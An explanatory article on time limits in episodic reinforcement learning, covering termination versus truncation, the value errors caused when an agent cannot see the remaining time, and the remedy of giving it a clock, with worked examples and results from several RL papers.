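# Time limits, clocks and time-based shortcuts in episodic reinforcement learning

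## Episodes, time limits and the two kinds of task

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Whatever it interacts with is its *environment*. Agents usually practise in *episodes*, each of which is one run in the environment, from a reset to an ending. Most training software also imposes a *time limit*, written $T$, which is the number of steps after which an episode ends regardless of what is happening. People often add the limit for convenience, but it changes how much reward the agent can still expect at any given moment, and therefore what it learns.

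### States, rewards and returns

In this example, an agent drives a car round a circuit and makes one decision per second. At each step the agent has a *state*, a description of its situation that includes the car's position, speed and tyre wear. It picks an *action*, such as braking or steering left, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, a single number. Here the reward is the distance covered in that second, scaled so that an ordinary safe pace earns 1. A *policy* is the rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to states. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward.

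What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. With no time limit, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the second counts for $\gamma$ times its size, the third for $\gamma^2$ times, and so on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount factor two roles. It keeps the infinite sum finite, and it favours policies that reach their goals sooner: at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. A car that holds the safe pace for ever has a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$.

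With a time limit the sum stops at $T$:

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1} R_{t+k}$$

Changing only the upper end of the sum changes the return considerably. The same car at the same safe pace has a return of 86.6 with 200 steps remaining, 39.5 with 50, 9.6 with 10, and 1 on the last step. Its position, speed and tyres could be identical in all four cases, and the *remaining time*, $T - t$, accounts for the whole difference.

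The reward a cutoff removes depends on the discount factor. If no single reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the rewards more than $n$ steps ahead add at most $r_{\max}\gamma^{n}/(1-\gamma)$ to the return. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound of this form to decide how far to run episodes past their nominal limit, because an artificial cutoff otherwise biases the estimates of future reward. For the car, it takes 459 extra steps to bring the missing part below one point, so the loss is not negligible in a run of a few hundred steps.

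The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from a state when the agent follows $\pi$ from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Writing value as a function of the state alone assumes the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current state and action, knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. A state that includes a car's position but not its speed lacks this property, since a car entering a bend at 50 km/h and one entering it at 200 km/h have different futures. A state that leaves out the time also lacks it if the run really stops at $T$, because situations with different prospects then share the same state, a defect called state aliasing.

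### The one-step target

An agent could estimate the value of a state by waiting for the episode to finish and adding up the rewards. Many algorithms avoid the wait by using the fact that returns nest inside each other: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The value of a state is therefore the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Suppose the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$. It forms a target from its current estimate $\hat v$,

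$$y = r + \gamma \hat v(s')$$

and shifts its estimate for $s$ part of the way towards it, by a step size $\eta$:

$$\hat v(s) \leftarrow \hat v(s) + \eta\,[\,y - \hat v(s)\,]$$

This is called *temporal-difference learning*, and using one estimate to update another is called *bootstrapping*. If the car's current state has an estimate of 80, the next state has 90 and the reward is 1, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 90 = 90.1$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate rises from 80 to 81.01. Over many passes, information about a distant crash or a fast straight spreads back to earlier states, one state at a time.

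At a true ending the target is the reward alone, $y = r$. Textbooks model this with an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. Its value is 0, so the term $\gamma \hat v(s')$ drops out. In the example, a car that has just hit the barrier will earn nothing more in this episode, and a target that included $\gamma \hat v(s')$ would wrongly count reward for laps it cannot drive. Conversely, if the software stops an undamaged car on the straight and the algorithm records a crash, the target for that state is 1 when it should be about 100.

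### Termination and truncation

Every update therefore depends on whether reward could have followed. A *termination* is an ending that belongs to the task, after which no reward can follow, such as the car's crash or a robot reaching the exit of a maze. A *truncation* is an ending imposed from outside, where reward would have followed if the run had continued. For example, the simulator might stop after 1,000 steps with the car in mid-corner, or a technician might halt a laboratory robot at closing time.

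A single environment can have both terminations and truncations. In Hopper, a standard benchmark in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forward, an episode ends when the robot falls, when its torso tilts backward, or after 1,000 steps. The fall and the tilt are terminations. The step limit is a truncation if the goal is for the robot to keep hopping.

OpenAI Gym, long the usual interface between agents and environments, returned a single "done" signal for both terminations and truncations. The interface has reported the two separately since version 0.26, as explained in *Handling Time Limits*, the Farama Foundation's official tutorial for Gymnasium, Gym's successor. Newer training code also makes this distinction. For example, *rl-triton* (2026), a library that computes learning targets on graphics processors, sets the next value to zero after a termination and uses a supplied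 continuation value after a truncation. The second rule is an instance of partial-episode bootstrapping.

The official definitions of termination and truncation differ slightly. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines termination by the state the agent has reached and truncation by time. In the tutorial, the distinction depends on whether the ending is part of the problem's definition, so a deadline inherent in the task counts as a termination, while a robot that strays out of bounds may count as truncated. The tutorial's criterion fits the calculation of the learning target better, because the target depends on whether reward can follow the ending, and a time limit can cause either a termination or a truncation.

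The designer decides whether a fall counts as a termination. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, treated falls in several simulated walking tasks as ordinary, penalised events after which the robot starts again and its later rewards still count. On the continuing tasks, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained on the episodic versions, using behaviour that led to more frequent resets but higher reward. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found a drawback of the same choice. With Hopper's original reward and no terminations, the agent could maximise its average reward by diving forward, falling, and diving again after each reset. To get hopping back, they had to remove a constant bonus from the reward and penalise each fall by 500 points.

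### Tasks with a deadline and tasks without one

In a *time-limited task*, only the reward earned before the deadline counts. Examples are a one-hour race decided by distance and packing as many boxes as possible before a lorry leaves. A *time-unlimited task* is meant to go on indefinitely, and any time limit serves only to organise training. Examples are inventory management, which Wan and colleagues cite, and keeping a robot walking for as long as its owner wants.

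Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, matched each kind of task to one of the two returns above. The finite sum $G_{t:T}$ is the right objective when the time limit is part of the task, and the infinite sum $G_t$ is right when it is not.

The best policies can differ sharply. Suppose the car can go flat out into the next bend, earning 1.5 in that second but hitting the barrier. On a circuit with no deadline, this is much worse than driving normally, which has a return of 100. In the final second of a timed race it is the best move, because normal driving earns only 1. With two seconds left, the best plan is to drive normally for one second and then go flat out, for a return of $1 + 0.99 \times 1.5 = 2.485$. Towers and colleagues describe the same effect in a race of $n$ laps. If crossing the finish line is a termination, the agent loses nothing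 by crashing just after it. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race would continue, so it gives up some reward within the race to drive more safely towards the end.

The same simulator can be used for either kind of task, depending on what the trainer wants the robot to do after training. Hopper with a 1,000-step limit, for example, can be used to train a robot to travel as far as possible in 1,000 steps or to hop indefinitely.

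### Why trainers cut episodes short anyway

Even when a task has no deadline, there are two reasons to limit the length of training episodes. First, as Towers and colleagues note, researchers have finite time for their experiments, and an agent in a task with no terminal states would never finish its first episode. Second, resets vary the agent's experience by moving it somewhere else in the environment. Without them, it may see only a small part of the environment.

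Farrahi and Mahmood tested the effect of resets on a modified version of Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must touch a target that moves after each success. They ran a continuing version of soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, ten times for a million steps, with and without a reset of the arm every 50 steps. Without resets, learning failed or was much slower in most runs, and the arm visited a far narrower range of states. It often sat still or stayed jammed against the limit of its base joint for long periods.

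Wan and colleagues found a similar gap with four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks, each run ten times for three million steps. They compared training without resets to training with random resets, which had a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at each step. For soft actor-critic, resets improved the final reward rate by about 1,384% on a swimming task and 201% on a standing-up task. When the task was to push an object to a target, resets changed no algorithm's result by more than about 2%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of resets, because the comparison used the best of the three reset rates.

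The same experiments show why resets helped. On the standing task, an agent without resets stayed stuck in a small region of poor states. On the swimming task, the measured angle of the swimmer's front tip drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, so the agent kept meeting values it had never seen. When the experimenters wrapped the angles into a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved several-fold without resets. Farrahi and Mahmood also recovered lost performance by making the policy more random whenever progress stalled. Resets are therefore a convenient remedy for weak exploration, but there are others.

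With a fixed limit, the number of steps already taken determines how many remain. If every episode stops at step 1,000, an agent at step 990 has ten steps left, so anything in its input that reveals the step number also reveals how much reward is still to come. Random resets don't have this side effect if every step carries the same chance of a reset, because the steps already taken then give no information about how many remain.

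### Shortcuts, and two kinds of cue

Whether an agent should exploit that information is part of a wider problem in machine learning. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that performs well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learned to classify by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched shape. The paper also cites a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

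A *legitimate cue* is a feature that the best policy would use in the situations where the agent will be deployed. A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts reward or the right action in training but not in deployment. Remaining time is a legitimate cue for a car that will enter one-hour races, because the best driver saves the tyres early and pushes them harder near the end. It is a spurious cue for a car that is trained in ten-minute episodes but meant to circulate all day, and a policy that relies on it may drive into the barrier at the ten-minute mark.

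If every episode stops at $T$ and nothing is counted afterwards, an agent receives the same rewards whether the deadline is part of the task or only a training setting, so training data alone cannot separate the two cases. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about the stars and moons. Shape and position fit the training images equally well, and the preference for shape comes from the people who set the problem. Hiding the clock does not remove the connection between time and reward. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can measure elapsed time from the start of an episode, which is enough if the limit never varies, and that ordinary observations such as distance travelled often rise with time. Time predicts reward in nearly every episodic set-up, so the question is when a policy should use it.

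## What goes wrong when the remaining time is hidden

When an agent's input leaves out the remaining time, situations with different expected returns can look identical to it. This is called state aliasing, and it forces the agent to assign these situations the same value and act the same way in them. Some tasks call for different actions at different times, so no policy that ignores time can master them. In other tasks, a good policy doesn't depend on the time, but the agent still fails to find it because episode endings it cannot predict distort the values it learns from.

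### A stack of identical environments

Pardo and colleagues picture a time-limited environment as a stack of $T$ copies of that environment, followed by a last layer that leads only to the end of the episode. Each step takes the agent to a new state and to the next copy. A nine-cell grid with a three-step limit, for example, contains 27 situations, because the agent can be in each cell with three, two or one steps left.

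An agent that sees both its cell and its layer faces a *Markov decision process*, a task whose states have the Markov property. An agent that sees only its cell has nine observations for 27 situations, so it faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The true state still has the Markov property, but the agent's observation does not.

The general problem is older than the work on time limits. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for an internal representation that confuses different states of the world, and showed that it destabilises reinforcement learning. The paper's agents confused states because they attended to only a few objects at a time. An agent with a hidden time limit may see every object perfectly and still not know the layer number.

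The cutoff looks random to an agent that can't see the remaining time, because some visits to a state end the episode and others don't, and nothing the agent observes explains the difference. The apparent chance of being cut off in a state is the share of visits to it that fall on the last step, which depends on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues point out that this chance is $1/T$ in the starting state for an agent that stays there for the whole episode, and zero for an agent that always leaves at once.

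Most policies fall between these extremes. Suppose $T = 100$ and the agent has a 2% chance at each step of leaving the starting state for good. It spends 43.4 steps there per episode on average, and in 13.5% of episodes it is still there at the last step. The apparent chance of a cutoff at each step in that state is therefore $0.135/43.4$, or about 0.3%, compared with 1% for the agent that never leaves. If the policy changes during training, so does this chance, even though the environment stays the same.

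That undermines a useful property of some learning algorithms. In a fully observed environment, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, finds the best actions however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, argued that no algorithm can keep this property when part of the state is hidden. How the agent acts during training determines how often each hidden state lies behind an observation, and therefore what the agent learns. Stored experience therefore goes out of date as the policy improves, which causes problems for algorithms that learn from it.

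### One state, four values

The smallest example has a single state and a single action. The agent earns 1 at every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the episode stops after 100 steps, with nothing counted afterwards. With $k$ steps left, the true value is

$$v_k = 1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^{k-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^k}{1 - 0.99}$$

On the last step, $k = 1$ and the value is 1. On the first step, $k = 100$ and the value is $(1 - 0.99^{100})/0.01 \approx 63.4$. An agent that sees the time can learn all 100 values, but one that doesn't has to settle on a single value, which depends on the learning method.

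Take one-step bootstrapping first. In each episode the agent makes 100 updates to the same estimate $\hat v$. In 99 of them the episode continues, so the target is $1 + 0.99\hat v$. In the other one the episode ends, and the target is 1. The estimate stops drifting when it equals the average target:

$$\hat v = \frac{99}{100}\,(1 + 0.99\,\hat v) + \frac{1}{100}\cdot 1 = 1 + 0.9801\,\hat v$$

This gives $\hat v = 1/0.0199 = 50.3$.

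An agent that waits for the end of each episode and averages the complete returns gets a different answer. From each of the 100 steps it records the return that really followed, which is the true value $v_k$ for that step, so its estimate is the mean of all of them:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\frac{1 - 0.99^k}{0.01} = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}0.99^k\right)$$

The last sum is 62.8, so the estimate is $100 \times (1 - 0.628) = 37.2$.

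The two numbers differ because one-step bootstrapping treats the cutoff as the same 1% risk at every step. Counting the current step, an agent facing that risk would always have 100 steps left on average, whereas the average over the steps of these episodes is 50.5. The value 50.3 would be right if the software ended episodes at random with a 1% chance per step, but it is too high for a fixed limit of 100.

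Singh and colleagues proved a general version of this for processes that never end. One-step bootstrapping converges, but usually not to the average of the true values of the states that look the same to the agent. In their example, two different observations lead to the same aliased observation with no reward. A reward of 2 reliably follows the aliased observation if the agent came from the first observation, but not if it came from the second. One-step bootstrapping gives the two starting observations the same value because it uses only the immediate reward and the value of the next observation, which are the same for both. Singh and colleagues add that averaging complete returns does find the correct average in tasks with true end states. A gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful sign that the agent's input is missing something.

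Even the correct average, 37.2, is a poor estimate for individual steps. It is 26 points too low at the start of the episode and 36 points too high at the end. The bootstrapped estimate of 50.3 is too high for the last 69 steps, by 49 points on the final step.

The bootstrapped estimate also does not settle unless the step size shrinks over time. With a fixed step size of 0.1, it climbs from about 46.4 to 51.5 during each episode, then drops back to 46.4 when the update at the cutoff uses a target of 1. The task has no randomness, so the hidden clock causes all of this movement.

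### The Last Moment problem

With only one action available, a wrong value can't lead to a wrong choice. Pardo and colleagues devised a two-state task in which the timing of the agent's actions matters a great deal. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of $-1$. The episode lasts exactly $T$ steps.

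The best plan is to stay for $T - 1$ steps and jump on the last one, when no time is left for penalties. This earns an undiscounted total of 1. Jumping on the first step earns 1 and then loses $T - 1$, for a total of $2 - T$. An agent without a clock sees the same state A at every step, so it can't tell which step is the last. Pardo and colleagues conclude that for any $T$ above 1, the best it can do is stay in place and earn 0.

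That is true of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation, although at $T = 2$ jumping at once also earns 0. It is not quite true of policies that choose at random. Suppose the agent jumps with probability $p$ at every step it spends in A, and let $E_T$ be its expected total reward. Either it jumps now and earns $2 - T$, or it stays and faces the same problem with one step fewer:

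$$E_T = p\,(2 - T) + (1 - p)\,E_{T-1}, \qquad E_1 = p$$

For $T = 2$ this gives $E_2 = p(1-p)$, which has a maximum of 0.25 at $p = 1/2$. With this policy, the agent jumps on the first step half the time, gaining 1 and then losing it. A quarter of the time it jumps on the second step and keeps the 1, and in the remaining quarter it never jumps. An agent that could see the clock would earn 1, while both deterministic policies without a clock earn 0.

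For $T = 3$ the formula gives $E_3 = p^2(p - 2)$, which is negative for every $p$ above zero, so staying is best. For longer limits the first term is negative and the second is never positive, so staying is still best. The paper's claim therefore holds for limits of three or more steps but needs an exception for a limit of two.

Random choice can help much more than this when the state is hidden. Singh and colleagues describe a task with two states that look the same, where the right action in one is the wrong action in the other. A right action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while a wrong one loses $R$ and leaves it where it is. An agent that always takes the same action earns $R$ at most once and then loses $R$ at every later step. An agent that flips a coin at each step averages 0. An agent that alternates between the two actions loses $R$ at most once and then earns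 it at every later step. Because $R$ can be arbitrarily large, so can the loss from confusing just two states. Alternating only requires the agent to keep track of elapsed time, so in this task, as in the Last Moment problem, an agent with a step counter can do almost as well as one that sees the full state.

### The Two-Goal Gridworld

The second problem appears in tasks where the best policy needs no clock. In the Two-Goal Gridworld, also from Pardo and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal in the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the one in the bottom-left. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps.

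The best policy is to head for a goal if one is within three moves and to stay put otherwise. An agent could follow this policy from its position alone, because an agent that starts three moves away with three steps left will be two moves away with two steps left. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, using random actions, until the values converged. The agent with a separate table of values for each time step learned the best policy, but the agent without separate tables learned to set off for a goal even when it had no chance of getting there.

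The error comes from bootstrapping. A cell next to the larger goal is worth $50 - 1 = 49$ whatever the time, because one step is always enough. From any cell further away, the agent's move costs 1. In two cases out of three the episode continues, and the agent adds the discounted value of the next cell. In the third case the episode ends there. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learned value of a cell $d$ moves from the goal is therefore

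$$v_d = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(-1 + 0.99\,v_{d-1}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-1) = -1 + 0.66\,v_{d-1}$$

The table below shows this calculation for the larger goal, ignoring the smaller one, and compares the result with the best an agent could achieve with three steps left and with one step left.

| Moves to the larger goal | Learned value, time hidden | Best value, 3 steps left | Best value, 1 step left |
|---|---|---|---|
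| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

The learned value of the cell four moves from the goal is about 12, although no episode can reach the goal from there. Each update looks reasonable. When an agent moves from the fourth cell to the third, the episode often continues, and the third cell has a positive value learned in episodes that began there. But together the updates join steps from different episodes into a four-step path, which is longer than any episode. An agent that acts on these values walks for three steps with a reward of −1 for each and never reaches the goal, when it could have stayed where it was for a total reward of 0.

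The factor of two-thirds assumes that the agent visits each cell equally often at each of the three time steps. Random starts and random actions make this roughly true, though less so near the goals, where episodes tend to end early. The paper reports that the agent always heads for the closest goal, but the recursion suggests a worse mistake. On a four-by-four grid, a cell two moves from the smaller goal is four moves from the larger one. Under the recursion, the route to the smaller goal has a value of 11.5 and the route to the larger one 12.0. The agent would therefore give up a goal it could reach, worth 17.8 from that cell, for one it could not reach in three steps. The two values are close enough that uneven visits to the cells could reverse their order.

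Methods that average complete returns avoid this leak because every complete return from the fourth cell is zero or negative. They still can't solve the Last Moment problem, where the agent needs to know the time to choose its action.

### Value curves and late plateaus in simulated robots

The same effects appear in larger tasks. Pardo and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and a second, the *critic*, to estimate values. They ran it on 19 control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with and without the remaining time in the agent's input. Both versions treated the time limit as a true ending.

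One of the tasks, InvertedPendulum, is close to the one-state example. A cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps, and once the agent has learned to do this, every moment looks much the same. The agent that saw the time quickly learned an accurate value curve, which falls exponentially as the limit approaches with a discount factor of 0.99, and in a straight line with no discounting. The agent that couldn't see the time slowly learned a single constant value for the whole episode.

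On several tasks, including the walking robots Walker2d and Humanoid, the standard agent kept pace with the time-aware one at first and then levelled off. Pardo and colleagues had reported the same pattern on Hopper, with a 300-step limit, in an earlier workshop version of the paper. They attribute it to agents reaching the time limit more often as they improve. Early in training, the robot falls over after a few dozen steps, and the critic can predict this termination because the robot is already tipping over. A skilled robot is still upright when the limit arrives, so its episodes end with no visible cause, and seemingly identical states produce very different returns.

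Without discounting, the standard agent often did much worse. All the remaining rewards then count in full, so the same posture can be worth 1,000 points or 1, depending on how much time is left. On Hopper, the standard agent learned to stand still and collect the small bonus for staying upright. These comparisons mix the two kinds of damage, because an agent with a clock learns from more consistent targets and can also act differently near the end.

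A robot meant to walk indefinitely has the same difficulty if its critic can't see the time and the software records each cutoff as a true ending. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once, with a limit of 20 seconds per episode. They note that the critic can predict resets after a fall but not after a timeout, because the episode time is not among the observations. Correcting for timeouts reduced the critic's error and raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground, though the robots could learn to walk without the correction. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots with soft actor-critic, also warns that treating timeouts as failures biases the critic's targets by dropping future value.

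### Why the harm is often small

Other evidence suggests that the problem hardly matters. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks to test which design choices affect performance, and found that special treatment of episodes that hit the time limit made no visible difference. They attributed this to the 1,000-step limit and concluded that long limits need no special handling. By contrast, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), citing Pardo and colleagues, calls the distinction between termination and truncation "the most consequential implementation detail".

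The length of the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Rudin and colleagues' robots made 50 decisions per second, so their 20-second episodes also lasted 1,000 steps. The length of training may matter more. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps and scored it by its average performance over the whole run, so the early period, when agents are still falling over, counted as much as the end. Rudin and colleagues' standard run lasted about 147 million steps, leaving far more time for skilled robots to reach the limit. Neither paper tested this explanation.

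The one-state example shows how much the time limit and the discount factor matter. The table lists the true value at the first step, with half the steps left, and at the last step, then the two estimates an agent without a clock would reach.

| Discount factor | Time limit | First step | Halfway | Last step | One-step bootstrapping | Complete returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
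| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4 | 39.5 | 1 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 1 | 91.0 | 90.1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.1 |

In the last two rows, a single number fits most of the episode fairly well. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, the true value stays above 90 until fewer than 230 steps remain, and the two estimates nearly agree until the end. A lower discount factor also confines the errors to the end, but it makes the agent short-sighted. At 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size.

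Pardo and colleagues give other reasons why agents without a clock often do well. Some time limits are so long that agents almost never reach them, as in the standard collection of Atari games, where an episode can last five minutes. In other tasks, an agent rarely meets the same state at two different times, so hiding the clock causes little confusion. The workshop version adds that a wrong value does no harm if it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. Because an agent chooses by comparing actions, it still picks the right one if it overestimates them all by 40 points.

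An agent may also be able to work out the time. Many agents receive a short stack of recent observations or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and either may partly make up for the missing clock. Observations that rise with time, such as distance travelled, can also help, but only while the link between distance and time holds. A robot that started further along the track than usual would estimate the wrong values.

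## Giving the agent the remaining time

When a deadline belongs to the task but the agent can't see the clock, the simplest remedy is to let it observe the remaining time. It can then value situations differently, and act differently in them, even if they differ only in remaining time. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and that second part shrinks as time runs out. Delayed harm from an action therefore matters less near the deadline, and an action whose benefits would come only after the deadline becomes worthless. For the same reason, a football team that is a goal down attacks more recklessly in the last minute than in the first half.

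### Solving the last step first

In the Queue of Cars, a task from Pardo and colleagues, the best action depends on how much time is left. A car is stuck behind a line of traffic, nine slots from its exit. If the driver stays in the queue, the car moves up one slot with probability 0.5. If the driver overtakes, the car moves up one slot with probability 0.8, stays where it is with probability 0.1, and crashes with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, so without discounting, the value of a situation is the probability of getting there in time.

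*Backward induction* finds the best action by starting at the deadline and working back. With one step left, only a car one slot from the exit can still leave in time. Queueing there succeeds with probability 0.5 and overtaking with probability 0.8, so the driver should overtake.

With two steps left, the same car should queue. Queueing gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$, because a failed attempt still leaves one step for overtaking. Overtaking immediately gives $0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$. A car two slots away must advance on both steps, so its best chance is to overtake twice, which gives $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

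Each stage needs only the values from the stage after it. If $v_k(s)$ is the best achievable value with $k$ steps left, then

$$v_k(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, v_{k-1}(S')\right], \qquad v_0(s) = 0$$

where $R$ is the next reward and $S'$ the next state. The table applies this rule, with no discounting, to the last three slots.

| Steps left | 1 slot from exit | 2 slots from exit | 3 slots from exit |
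|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overtake, 0.80 | too late | too late |
| 2 | queue, 0.90 | overtake, 0.64 | too late |
| 3 | queue, 0.95 | overtake, 0.78 | overtake, 0.51 |
| 4 | queue, 0.98 | queue, 0.87 | overtake, 0.68 |
| 5 | queue, 0.99 | queue, 0.92 | queue, 0.77 |

A car two slots from the exit should overtake if it has three steps left and queue if it has four. A driver without a clock has to do the same thing in both cases. For a car one slot away with five steps left, the best rule without a clock is always to queue, which fails 3.1% of the time. A driver with a clock queues for four steps and overtakes on the last, which fails 1.25% of the time.

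Applied to the Last Moment problem, the same method gives the plan of waiting and then jumping on the last step. With two steps left, jumping earns 1 and then loses it, while staying keeps the chance to earn 1 on the next step. Jumping any earlier is worse still. (In a revised version of their paper, Pardo and colleagues add the exception, worked out earlier, for a clockless agent with a two-step limit.)

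Backward induction comes from dynamic programming and rests on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Control theorists have long treated remaining time as part of the state in problems with a deadline. Pardo and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning researchers and the designers of popular benchmarks have largely overlooked this practice.

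### Learning without knowing the odds

Backward induction requires the probabilities of every outcome, which a learning agent doesn't have. Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, considered an agent that must learn under a deadline. Ordinary algorithms can handle this case if the state includes time, but Harada showed that this approach is inefficient because it ignores what the designer knows about the environment's structure.

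In the Queue of Cars, the odds of moving up a slot don't depend on the time left, so an attempt to overtake with seven steps left is also evidence about overtaking with two. An algorithm that treats every pairing of slot and time as an unrelated state has to learn the odds again for each one. Pardo and colleagues say that Harada's $Q_T$-learning could consider many moments at once, an advantage they gave up to cover tasks whose rewards or rules change during the episode. *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon* also covers such tasks and defines a variant of Q-learning for them.

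A more recent method closely follows backward induction. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020) train a separate value function for each number of future steps $h$. The one-step function predicts only the next reward. The $h$-step function learns from the next reward plus the estimate for $h-1$ steps, or for some shorter horizon. No value function bootstraps from itself, so an error in one cannot feed back into its own target. Ordinary one-step bootstrapping allows this feedback, as in the single-state example, where the estimate was part of its own target 99 times out of 100. The drawback is that the method needs a separate prediction for each horizon.

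### Putting the clock in the input

Pardo and colleagues use a single network and add one number to its observations, the remaining time scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The learning target also takes account of the clock:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, including at the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s', T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the remaining time as an input, the network can predict when the episode will end, and steps that used to give conflicting targets for the same input now have different inputs.

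Because of this scaling, each step changes the clock input by only 0.002 when the limit is 1,000 steps, compared with 0.04 when the limit is 50. At a discount factor of 0.99, the value of a steady reward barely changes for most of a 1,000-step episode and then drops steeply, so the network must fit nearly all of the drop in the last quarter of the clock's range. A reading of 0 also means 500 steps left under one limit and 25 under the other, so a policy that has to work under several limits needs a common scale, such as steps left divided by the longest limit.

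Such a policy also needs the remaining time rather than the elapsed time. At step 40 an agent may have ten steps left or 960, depending on the limit. Backward induction covers shorter limits without extra computation, since the row for three steps left in the table above is also the solution to a three-step task. A learned policy may not cover them. If every training run starts from a standstill and lasts 300 steps, the agent never practices starting from a standstill with ten steps left. Pardo and colleagues say that their approach extends to varying limits, but their main comparison used one fixed limit per task.

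A recurrent network can count steps itself and learn when episodes usually end, but it can't work out the remaining time if the limit changes between episodes without warning. Pardo and colleagues prefer an explicit clock because it is simpler and makes the learned policy easier to diagnose. A researcher can hold the observation fixed, advance the clock and see whether the action changes. They add that real time can replace the step count on a physical robot.

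### PPO with and without the clock

In the Queue of Cars, PPO agents with the clock learned to adapt optimally to the remaining time and the distance to the exit. Agents without the clock could only learn a fixed mix of queueing and overtaking for each slot, and they settled on different suboptimal mixes depending on the random seed.

Pardo and colleagues tested the clock on 19 simulated control tasks, using a standard PPO implementation with its published settings and ten seeds per task. The limit was 1,000 steps, except in Reacher, where it was 50. They report that the clock significantly improved performance and stability, and that agents with it scored higher on multiple tasks, though not all. They show learning curves for each task but give no figure for the average gain. The revised version of the paper reports nine tasks instead of 19 and draws the same conclusion.

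The gain was largest with a discount factor of 1, where standard PPO often diverged. The discount factor also determines the agent's objective. Pardo and colleagues scored agents by the plain sum of rewards over an episode, and only a factor of 1 makes the training objective match that score. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004 at the first step. The plain sum stays finite because the episode has a deadline, and the clock makes it practical to train on that sum. Many people still use a factor below 1 in time-limited tasks to give priority to early rewards.

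### The Hopper's leap

Behaviour changed most clearly in Hopper, the one-legged robot, with a limit of 300 steps. Time-aware agents learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw themselves forward just before the limit to gain extra distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". An episode ends early if the robot's height drops below 0.7 metres, and they compared its average final pose with that height. Only the time-aware agents reliably made the leap.

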